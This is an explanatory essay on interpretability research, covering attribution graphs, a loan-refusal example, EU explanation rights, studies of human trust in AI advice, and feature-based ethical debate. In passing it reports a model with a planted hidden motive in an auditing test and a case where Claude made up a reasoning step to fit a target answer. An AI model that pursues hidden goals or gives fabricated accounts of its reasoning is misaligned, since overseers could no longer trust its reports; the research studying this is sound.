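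In both cases, the researchers steered with the top 100 features by attribution, then with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the bad model and a normal one. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The same feature came top in both cases, one that was active on heated political argument and that the researchers called "provocative". Turning it up increased misalignment by 53 per cent in one case and undesirable validation by 40 per cent in the other.

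The formula assumes that the gradient stays about the same as the feature changes. If the output has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero and the estimate can miss a large effect. The researchers also averaged over many prompts to reduce noise, so their results explain a tendency better than a single answer. Someone who received bad advice about her medicine would learn that the model tends to give provocative answers, but not why it named that drug.

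### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is meant to explain a single answer, including the steps in between. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out Anthropic's method:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.
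2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLPs, which gives a replacement model made of features. In a smaller test model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original half the time, on tokens that the original had predicted correctly but without great confidence.
3. They correct the replacement for one prompt. They run the original model, record what the transcoder gets wrong at each point, and add the difference back as error terms. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier one. The corrected replacement now gives exactly the original output.
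4. They calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output, using essentially the same arithmetic as for ordinary transcoders. The contributions to a feature add up to its score before the threshold.
5. They prune the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.
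6. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
7. They change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The last step is essential because the exact match in step 3 is not evidence that the graph is right. Even a transcoder that had learned nothing would match exactly after correction. The error terms would make up the whole difference, and nobody can label an error term or trace it back to the prompt.

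The share that features explain also depends on how researchers count it. For one prompt, features explained 80 per cent by a measure that scores each step separately, but 61 per cent by a stricter measure that scores complete paths from the prompt to the output. The two can differ because losses build up over several steps. If an answer takes three steps and features supply 80 per cent of the input at each, only about 51 per cent of the influence (0.8³) runs through features all the way.

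In broader tests of the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues found that the calculated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but differed more with each layer after that. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain of steps.

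### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained two routes from Dallas to Austin. In the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that push the model to name a capital. The Texas and name-a-capital features together promoted "Austin". The shorter route linked Dallas directly to Austin.

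The researchers chose their labels and groups before testing them. They suppressed each group in the original model by setting its features to negative multiples of their normal values, a stronger change than removing them. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the name-a-capital features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the name-a-capital features, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

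The best test in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" swaps one state's features for another's. The original prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers replaced Dallas with Oakland and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and turned on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing a feature can damage an answer in many ways, but it is hard to explain why the swap produces the capital of the substituted state unless the model uses those features to represent the state.

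Which features explain the answer "Austin" depends on what the model could have said instead. The Texas features explain why it said "Austin" and not "Sacramento", while the name-a-capital features explain why it named a capital at all. The experiments don't show how much the direct link contributed to the answer, and Lindsey and colleagues found several routes at once in almost every prompt they studied.

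The size of a feature's contribution also doesn't show whether an answer depends on it. In another case, the team asked a model with a hidden motive, like the one in the NLA auditing test, for the best ingredient to put in soup, and it answered "Chocolate". Features for the hidden motive contributed only weakly to that answer, less than features for recipes in general. Yet when the team suppressed the motive features, the answer became "vegetables".

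### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight, by their own judgement, for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even in those, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model did. A bank that had to explain every refusal could not choose only the cases that worked.

One large omission is how attention patterns form, because the method copies them from the original run. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where option B is 1945. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because it drew on the token "B", but it doesn't show the more important step of how the model selected that option.

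Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) partly filled this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention head, which moves information between tokens, gives each pair of tokens a score. They split this score into contributions from pairs of features, one on each token. In the multiple-choice example, the important heads responded to a feature for correct answers that was active around the correct option, 1945. The researchers confirmed the feature's role by suppressing it there and turning it on at the wrong options.

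The extension still doesn't automatically show why a head ignored the other tokens, and it makes contributions through the MLPs harder to calculate. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a newer method that traces the causes of attention from a single run, without a replacement model.

Error terms can also hide the part of the graph that would explain a decision. When someone asked Claude for malicious software in garbled text that mixed capital and small letters, it refused. Almost everything in the graph on the garbled words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the source of the refusal. The transcoder does worst on unusual text, which may be where an explanation matters most.

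The graphs normally include only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature that stayed off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer a question are active by default, and familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model made something up about a name, a researcher needs to know why those features were off. A loan applicant could face the same difficulty if the model rejected her application because nothing in her file activated a feature for reliable repayment. That feature would not appear in the graph unless someone thought to add it.

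Feature labels can be wrong even when the links between features are right. Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, where they could check every feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and found that they had mislabelled some. One feature they had taken to mean "the sum ends in 5" was in fact active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They expect these mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as refusals.

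Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can usually get the overall picture from a successful graph in one or two hours, plus time for checks. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version for open models, and Neuronpedia reports that researchers from several other organisations have replicated and extended the work. A bank using an open model could therefore build these graphs itself, but doing so for every applicant would be expensive.

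### An invented loan refusal

All the numbers in this example are invented. A bank has a language model read loan applications and answer "refuse" or "approve". The model gives each answer a score, and the margin is the score for "refuse" minus the score for "approve". If the margin is above zero, the model refuses. For one applicant the margin is 2.0, and an analyst traces it to three sources:

| Source | Contribution to refusal | Margin without it |
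|---|---|---|
| Low-income feature | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Postcode feature | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The two named features contribute 1.4 of the 2.0 margin, or 70 per cent. The bank might tell the applicant that the model refused her mainly because of her income, but with the income feature removed, the margin is still 0.9 and the model still refuses her. With both named features removed, the margin is 0.6, and the model refuses her for reasons nobody can identify.

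Although coverage is 70 per cent, the missing 30 per cent would have been enough for a refusal and is twice the contribution of the postcode. It could reflect her savings, sex or nationality, or it could be the net result of larger opposing effects, such as 1.6 towards refusal and 1.0 towards approval.

Removing a feature differs from changing a fact about the applicant. Suppose she had earned €40,000 instead of €24,000. The low-income feature would be off, and a feature for adequate income might turn on, contributing −1.0. If nothing else changed, the margin would be 0.3 + 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.1, and the model would approve the loan. Her income therefore made the difference in the sense that matters to her, even though the model still refused the loan when the low-income feature was removed.

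These sums are valid only if each contribution is independent of the others. Low income might instead add 0.8 by itself, the postcode nothing by itself, and the two together a further 0.6. If the analyst splits that 0.6 evenly, he gets 1.1 for income and 0.3 for the postcode, as in the table. But removing the postcode feature would lower the margin by 0.6, twice the figure in the table, and removing the income feature would lower it by 1.4, because the joint effect would go too. The table also doesn't show that the postcode counts only against applicants with low incomes, which a regulator would want to know.

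The error term can also interact with the features. An attribution graph treats it as fixed, but in the real model it depends on the loan application, just as the features do. If removing the income feature also moved the error term from 0.6 to −0.5, the margin would fall to −0.2 and the model would approve the loan. Other parts of the model could also compensate for the removal. Kamath and colleagues suspect this happened in one of their experiments, where they had to alter more than twice as many attention heads when the others were free to respond as when the others were held fixed. The analyst has to run the altered model to find out how removing a feature would affect the decision.

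### What European law requires

A refused applicant in the European Union may have a right to an explanation under two laws. One, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers decisions made solely by automated means. The leading ruling on the GDPR right, the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a woman who wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good.

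The Court decided that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let her contest the decision. A company can't avoid explaining because its system is complicated, and it can't just hand over a formula or a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

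The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that only sounds plausible, which is close to what researchers mean by "faithful". An attribution graph is meant to be faithful, but one with dozens of features and error terms would not meet the requirement to be concise and easy to understand. The explanation "mainly because of your income" is easy to understand, but in the invented case it leaves out a third of the margin and a possible interaction with the postcode.

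The kind of explanation the Court suggested doesn't require an SAE. The bank can change one entry in the application at a time, such as the income or the postcode, and run the model again. It could then tell the applicant that the model would have approved the loan at an income of €40,000, and that a different postcode alone would not have helped. She can check whether the bank has her income right, and decide whether to apply again after a pay rise.

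Such a test works only if the bank thinks of the relevant facts to vary and the altered application still makes sense, for example by including payslips that match the new income. Even when its result is true for one applicant, the test can miss unfairness to others. Her postcode didn't decide her case, but it could decide the case of someone whose margin would otherwise be −0.2. A regulator would have to vary the postcode across many applications to find that out.

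The other law is the *EU AI Act*. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, so it can apply even when a loan officer makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the bank, as the organisation that used the system, to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses.

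It isn't clear when this right begins. The main rules for these systems, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

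Much of what Article 86 covers lies outside the model. To explain the system's role, the bank has to say whether the loan officer saw the application herself, what else she considered, and whether she was free to overrule the recommendation. The model's features don't contain that information, so even a complete and faithful account of them would not be enough. The bank also doesn't need features for the part of the explanation it can get by changing the application and seeing how the recommendation changes.

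Features could still help the bank's own investigators. If changing the postcode has a surprisingly large effect, a graph of the features might show whether the model connects the postcode with average incomes or with an ethnic group. If the investigators don't know which part of a long application to vary, the features that favoured refusal over approval would suggest where to start. Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude worked backwards from a target answer and made up a step in its working to fit.

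A regulator or judge could use the same evidence. If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the protected information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Experts could then examine a graph, including its error terms, while the applicant receives a plain statement of what would have changed the result. In the Austrian case, the experts would hardly have needed a graph. The agency's information suggested very good credit, but its assessment had led to a refusal, and the Austrian court could see that contradiction without looking inside the scoring system.

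## Do explanations lead people to trust AI only when they should?

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. In the invented hospital, doctors trusted the model more after the supplier added a panel of features, and then accepted more of its wrong advice. Since 2018, researchers have run many experiments to test whether real people do the same. The explanations in these experiments did not come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but participants had to choose, as the doctors did, whether to follow the advice or overrule it.

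### A model with nothing hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had 1,250 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model, which multiplied facts about each apartment by fixed numbers and added the results. Some participants saw those numbers, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. The two versions were about equally accurate and gave the same price for almost every apartment in the test.

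People who saw the numbers in the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. They were also more confident in it than people who saw only the eight-fact model's prices, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Yet they followed its predictions no more closely, even though they would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting them unchanged.

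The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment much too high. People who could see the numbers corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average.

This result challenges the expectation that faithful explanations produce warranted trust, because the participants saw the model itself. Two further experiments suggest what went wrong. When people estimated all the prices before seeing the model, those who then saw its numbers corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out an apartment's odd layout, the gap between the transparent and opaque models nearly disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers gave people too much to take in, so they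 overlooked the extra bathrooms. A doctor reading a long list of features might overlook an unusual symptom for the same reason.

### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

Several studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was much better at the task than the people. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often, including blind trust, would have raised their accuracy.

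They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, where the AI was right 84 per cent of the time, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test, where it was right 65 per cent of the time. The team recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each group. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

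On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time on their own, 89 per cent when shown the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when also shown an explanation. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could easily spot its mistakes.

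Participants liked the explanations more than their own results justified. On the logic questions, 63 per cent of those who saw one kind of expert-written explanation called the AI's help useful, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only its answer and confidence. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

### Thinking first, and checks that take little effort

If people accept AI advice too readily, an interface could make them think before showing it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with photographs of meals. The 199 people in the analysis had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give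 their own answer first.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately chose the ingredient it suggested 64 per cent of the time and the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. In the slower conditions, where people thought first, these figures were 48 and 27 per cent. People with no AI chose the right ingredient in 49 per cent of these cases, so thinking first only partly reduced the harm from wrong advice. Over all the questions, both groups with AI were right a little over half the time, and people without it were right 42 per cent of the time.

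Average trust was 3.91 out of 5 in the faster conditions and 3.72 in the slower ones, not a significant difference. A hospital that measured only trust might therefore have missed the change in behaviour. People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Everyone who had the AI's help could see explanations, so the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest why explanations so often fail. If checking the AI's advice takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will just accept the advice. An explanation should help when the task is hard and the explanation makes checking easy.

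They tested this with mazes. In the first study, 340 people had to say which of four exits was the real one, with advice from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Half of them also saw its suggested path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the path made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits and got more answers right. In later studies, explanations helped more when they were easier to follow, and people accepted less wrong advice when a right answer earned them more money. The researchers designed the task to keep differences in trust from affecting the results, so their findings are about reliance.

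The mazes are a favourable case because a drawn path can prove the answer. If the path reaches an exit without crossing a wall, that exit is right, however the AI found it. A list of features proves much less, because a doctor can quickly check that a letter mentions chest pain, but that doesn't establish that the patient is urgent. The list would help her most when a label contradicts the letter, such as "penicillin allergy" beside a letter that says the patient has no allergies.

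### Trust ratings and decisions since 2025

Newer results are still mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that an intervention such as an explanation made people's reliance on AI more appropriate in 7 and less appropriate in 5, and had no clear effect in 6.

Explanations often raise trust ratings, but an average rating doesn't measure whether people trusted the right suggestions. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked arousals, which are brief disturbances in sleep. Their average trust in the AI was 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them, compared with 8.4 for their own unaided work. One participant trusted the explanations but performed poorly, and the researchers judged that trust to be misplaced. Full explanations also raised trust scores significantly in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable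 AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026).

The Court of Justice suggested telling a customer who has been refused how far different data would have changed the result. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations of this kind. People relied on the AI more when the explanation gave a range of values that would change its decision, but not significantly more when it gave a single value. But the range made no difference when the researchers hid some of the key facts about the case. Relying on the AI more is an improvement only if the additional advice people accept is right.

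In *Engaging with AI*, a study of meal planning for diabetes, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions each, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the AI was wrong, participants who had started with the right answer switched to a wrong one in 94 of 203 cases (46 per cent). The researchers then added one of six kinds of support. Text explanations raised ratings of the system's reliability from 4.7 to 5.6, but trust ratings went from 5.2 to 4.9, a change small enough to be due to chance. The paper is inconsistent about which kinds of support improved accuracy, so it is better evidence of the harm bad advice can do than of how to prevent it.

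### Explanations from language models

Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how such explanations affect people who can follow them but mostly can't solve the problem themselves. They recruited five groups of 25 high school graduates and showed each person eight hard problems in maths, physics and chemistry with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they judged an answer correctly.

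| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments create false trust, but their figures only weakly support this. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation. The increase was 4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, since each group judged about 100 wrong answers. Arguments on both sides had encouraging results, with people accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but the 7-point drop in accepted wrong answers could also be due to chance.

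The helpfulness ratings are more worrying. In 83 per cent of cases, people said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57 per cent for the model's own reasoning. But a different model had written the argument afterwards, so it could not be a record of how the first model reached its answer.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness as separate qualities of an explanation. The one-sided argument was very plausible, not at all faithful, and possibly slightly useful.

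Adding other information to a model's answer may work better than adding an explanation. According to Palod and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. The paper also found that showing sources, or inconsistencies in what the model had written, made people rely less on wrong answers.

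### Explanations only when trust is low

An explanation that makes people accept more advice should help most when they accept too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this with graduates who answered science questions and doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 cases. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice, learned the right answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

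Doctors' trust in the AI had a large effect on their next decision. They accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise.

The researchers then showed some participants a short argument for the AI's answer, but only when their last trust rating was 4 or less. In low-trust cases where the person had first disagreed with the AI, inappropriate reliance (the share of wrong advice accepted plus the share of right advice rejected) fell by 9 to 38 per cent depending on the task, and accuracy rose by 10 to 19 per cent. Showing the argument every time worked less well and made the doctors less accurate.

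For people with very high trust, the researchers listed reasons why the AI might be wrong. This reduced inappropriate reliance in high-trust disagreements by 19 to 36 per cent. In a separate test on the science questions, a forced ten-second pause also helped when trust was high, although it gave people no new information about the AI.

These are among the best results for explanations, but they don't show that explanations must be faithful to help. In the main experiments, the researchers simulated the AI by drawing right and wrong answers at random, and GPT-4o wrote arguments for them. The arguments couldn't be faithful because no reasoning had produced the answers. They helped because they appeared when people were too sceptical.

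The method would be hard to copy in a hospital. Participants learned the right answer after every case, while a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a patient needed urgent care. Users also have to report their trust each time, because the researchers couldn't reliably infer it from behaviour. The study also had only 20 doctors in each group.

### Trivia players and their AI teammates

Most experiments use novices who are new to the AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) instead ran two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On one type of question, a team agreed on its own answer and then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The team then gave a final answer, which counted towards its score.

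Teams and AIs did better together than either did alone. The players missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to benefit from a right suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them 1.7 per cent of the time. Their share of wrong answers fell from 28 to 18 per cent over the rounds. These figures are much better than those from the meal-planning study, perhaps because the players knew the subject, answered first and had time to learn how each AI behaved.

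But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to a right suggestion 64.5 per cent of the time. When people and AI disagreed, the AIs' confidence scores were hardly better than chance at indicating which answer was right.

Explanations that referred to specific clues in the question made players 12 per cent more likely to give up a wrong answer. But players also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, even though coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. Labels such as "chest pain" and "rapid weight loss" would have the same superficial resemblance to a referral letter. Because every team saw explanations, we can't tell from the tournaments how the players would have done without them.

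### What five medical experts could predict

Some researchers have shown SAE features to medical experts. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), who work at the health company Doctolib, trained SAEs on a system that searches medical texts. The system turns a question and each passage into lists of numbers, then returns the passages whose numbers best match the question's. The SAEs' features include "kidney stones" and "quality of life".

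Five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features, each paired with a passage of text, and rated from 1 to 4 how likely the feature was to be active on that passage. The feature was active in 15 of the 30 pairs. The experts' average rating was correct for 27 pairs. In the other three, the feature was active but the experts expected it to be inactive.

This is good evidence that doctors can understand some SAE labels, though with only 30 passages, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 97 per cent. The result also applies only to the clearest labels, because the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the best interpretability scores, out of thousands in their SAEs. The experts' pooled ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth. When a language model did a similar task with a much wider range of features, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.44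 on texts from the training collection, and 0.23 to 0.33 on other collections.

The test measures whether a label is clear. It doesn't measure warranted trust, because the experts had no advice to accept or reject and nothing to lose by being wrong. If the search system had returned passages in random order but kept the same features and descriptions, it would have deserved less trust. The experts would still have scored 27 out of 30, because they never saw a ranking.

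Bouchacourt and Brison also give an example of how features might help someone judge a search result. A user asks which laboratory tests newborns taking retinoids, a group of drugs, need. The system ranks a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer twenty-third. Features for laboratories, retinoids and surveillance favour the wrong passage, and only "infant health" favours the right one. A doctor who saw this might realise that the system had ignored the patients' age. But the researchers already knew which passage was right, and they didn't test whether doctors would notice.

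Other medical work has also focused on the features. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, judged features from a chest X-ray model by correlation, entropy and the names another model gave them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) used a model to describe features of medical scans. Measures like these can't show whether radiologists would make better decisions with the features.

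No experiment seems to have shown people SAE features alongside a model's advice and measured their trust or reliance. Searches of the preprint server arXiv for work since 2025 found none, although one could have appeared in a medical journal. Metzger and colleagues' expectation that features will increase doctors' trust therefore still seems untested.

### The missing experiment

A hospital could run such an experiment on old referral letters, since it already knows which of those patients were urgent. No patient would be at risk, and a bonus for each correct decision would give the doctors a financial stake in their decisions. The advice would have to come from a real language model, because a simulated one has no features. Each doctor would read 40 letters, chosen so that the model is right on 30 and wrong on 10.

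The doctors would give their own answer, see the advice, make a final decision and rate their trust. Answering first can itself change how people treat advice, as it did in the apartment experiments, so half the doctors in each group would skip that step. Everyone would see the model's confidence. Six groups would differ in what else they saw:

| Group | What the doctors also see | Result that would support a view |
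|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Nothing | None (comparison group) |
| True labels | The features that most affected this advice | Less wrong advice accepted than with no labels or shuffled ones, and no less right advice: features can earn trust directly |
| Shuffled labels | Features from another letter with the same complaint and the same advice | None (control for the true labels) |
| Auditor's warning | A note on the kinds of letter where an auditor with an SAE found faults | Better decisions than with true labels: features mainly serve experts |
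| Written description | A natural language autoencoder's account of the activation | Better decisions than with true labels: other ways of reading models work better |
| Test record | The model's accuracy on similar letters | Decisions at least as good as in any other group: trust can rest on testing |

The shuffled labels have to look sensible. If a letter about chest pain came with the label "broken ankle", doctors would notice the mismatch, giving the true labels an unfair advantage. Labels from a similar letter would look right but contain no information about how the model handled this one. The auditor's warning and the written description also need controls, such as a warning from an auditor who worked without an SAE and a description of another patient's letter.

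The researchers would have to count right and wrong advice separately. Suppose that doctors with advice alone accept 24 of the 30 right recommendations and 4 of the 10 wrong ones. They make 30 correct decisions, 24 by accepting right advice and 6 by rejecting wrong advice. With shuffled labels, they accept 27 right recommendations and 6 wrong ones, which gives 31 correct decisions. The shuffled labels would appear to have helped, but only because the model is usually right and the doctors accepted more of both kinds of advice. With true labels, they might accept 27 right and 3 wrong, for 34 correct decisions. The true labels would then have helped them tell good advice from bad. If they accepted 27 and 6 again, they would be responding to the presence of labels rather than their meaning.

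A second session would apply Jacovi and Miller's test by swapping in a worse model partway through. The doctors would get no feedback, so they could notice the change only from the letters, the advice and anything else their group saw. If trust fell more with true labels than with shuffled labels or no labels, the true labels would be making trust depend on the model's quality.

None of the groups tests Amugongo and colleagues' view that trust should be placed in the people responsible for a system. Researchers could tell some doctors which people would investigate and correct any mistake, but a promise made in an experiment is a poor substitute for a hospital's record of keeping such promises.

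The experiment would need more doctors than most studies have recruited. Each group would need about 350 decisions on wrong advice, or 36 doctors making 10 each, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 30 per cent in how often doctors accept it. Decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike, which could raise the number to nearly 70 doctors per group. Six groups would then need about 400 doctors.

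## Can shared sight of a model's features produce ethical agreement?

The doctors in that experiment would agree on what a good decision is, because the hospital later found out which patients were urgent. Many disputes about AI can't be checked this way. People who argue over whether a chatbot is politically biased, or whether a bank's model treats a neighbourhood unfairly, may want different things from the system. Some researchers hope that readable features could help in these disputes too, by giving people with different values the same facts to argue from.

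### From shared facts to shared decisions

The strongest version of the proposal assumes that people argue about a model's ethics largely because they can't see why it does what it does. When they disagree over whether an answer reflects prejudice or common sense, they are guessing at its cause. If everyone could see which concepts drove the answer, they would have a fact to check and wouldn't need to share a moral theory. For example, a Catholic and a utilitarian can both object to a model that marks down job applicants with foreign names, and once they see the feature responsible, they can agree to remove it.

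*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) comes closest to arguing that shared sight of a model's features can produce ethical agreement. Naseem wants tools that let cultural communities audit the parts of a model that affect their values, and argues that showing whose preferences a model prioritizes would enable "democratic deliberation about alignment targets". Sengupta and colleagues make the narrower claim that a regulator could use a model's traceable circuits to confirm that its decision rules comply with anti-discrimination norms. Neither paper predicts that people who see the same features will agree. Naseem also warns that somebody has to decide whose view of a culture counts, and that reducing a culture to a few features could reinforce stereotypes.

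Some of the supporting evidence is weak. Naseem writes that SAEs have found separate features for moral reasoning based on duties, consequences and virtues, but the cited article is about personalising language models to individual users.

How much features could help depends on what people disagree about:

- **What the model does.** Does a bank's model refuse more people from one district? Counting its decisions answers this without looking inside.
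- **What causes it.** Does the district's name lower an applicant's chances, or do people there have lower incomes? Features can help here, although changing the name and running the model again is often simpler.
- **What the model ought to do.** Should the district's name count at all? No feature contains the answer.

The proposal therefore works best when people disagree about causes but already share the relevant values. The foreign-names case is easy because almost everyone thinks a name should not affect a job application.

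### A district's name

In an invented example, a bank uses a language model to decide on loans, and an SAE has a feature that is active on the name of one district, Northfield. The bank's risk officer and a residents' group have different values, but both accept that this feature affects the decisions.

Suppose 100 applicants come from Northfield and 100 from elsewhere, and their applications are otherwise alike. Twelve of the Northfield applicants would fail to repay, compared with six of the others. The bank lends when the risk is below 10 per cent. With the feature on, the model puts the risk at 12 per cent for Northfield and 6 per cent elsewhere, so the bank refuses everyone from Northfield. With the feature off, the model can't distinguish the two groups, so it puts everyone's risk at 9 per cent (18 out of 200) and the bank lends to them all.

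The risk officer thinks the refusals are fair because the name helps predict default and the model would refuse anyone else with a 12 per cent risk. Ignoring the name would mean 12 more bad loans, which other customers would have to pay for. The residents point to the 88 people who would have repaid. They think it is wrong to refuse someone because of what her neighbours do, and they say a district where nobody can borrow will stay poor.

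Both sides have their facts right, but they disagree about whether an accurate prediction is enough to make a decision fair. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al.) notes that the same data can lead to different conclusions under different definitions of fairness. It adds that fairness may be hard to find inside a model because it depends on a broader context. That context might include why people in Northfield have more trouble repaying.

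Further facts could still change someone's mind. Suppose investigators found that the feature was also active on surnames common in one ethnic group, and that it raised the estimated risk for people with those surnames who repaid as reliably as anyone else. The risk officer would then have to object by his own standard. But further facts can also cause new disagreement. If the residents had assumed that low incomes explained the refusals, they would have a new grievance once they learned that the name of their district was responsible.

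Nobody seems to have tested whether seeing a model's features brings people closer to agreement. An experiment could ask people who disagree about a model's refusals what caused the refusals and whether they were fair, before and after showing them the relevant feature. They might come to agree about the cause but still disagree about fairness.

The residents would also need help to see the feature. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* examines two ways of explaining government algorithms: opening them to inspection and telling people what would have changed a decision. Pamuk argues that both leave people in a problematic relationship of dependence, despite their promise of empowerment. With SAEs, the residents would have to rely on the bank's expert or find their own, and the two experts might disagree.

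### Who decides what a feature means?

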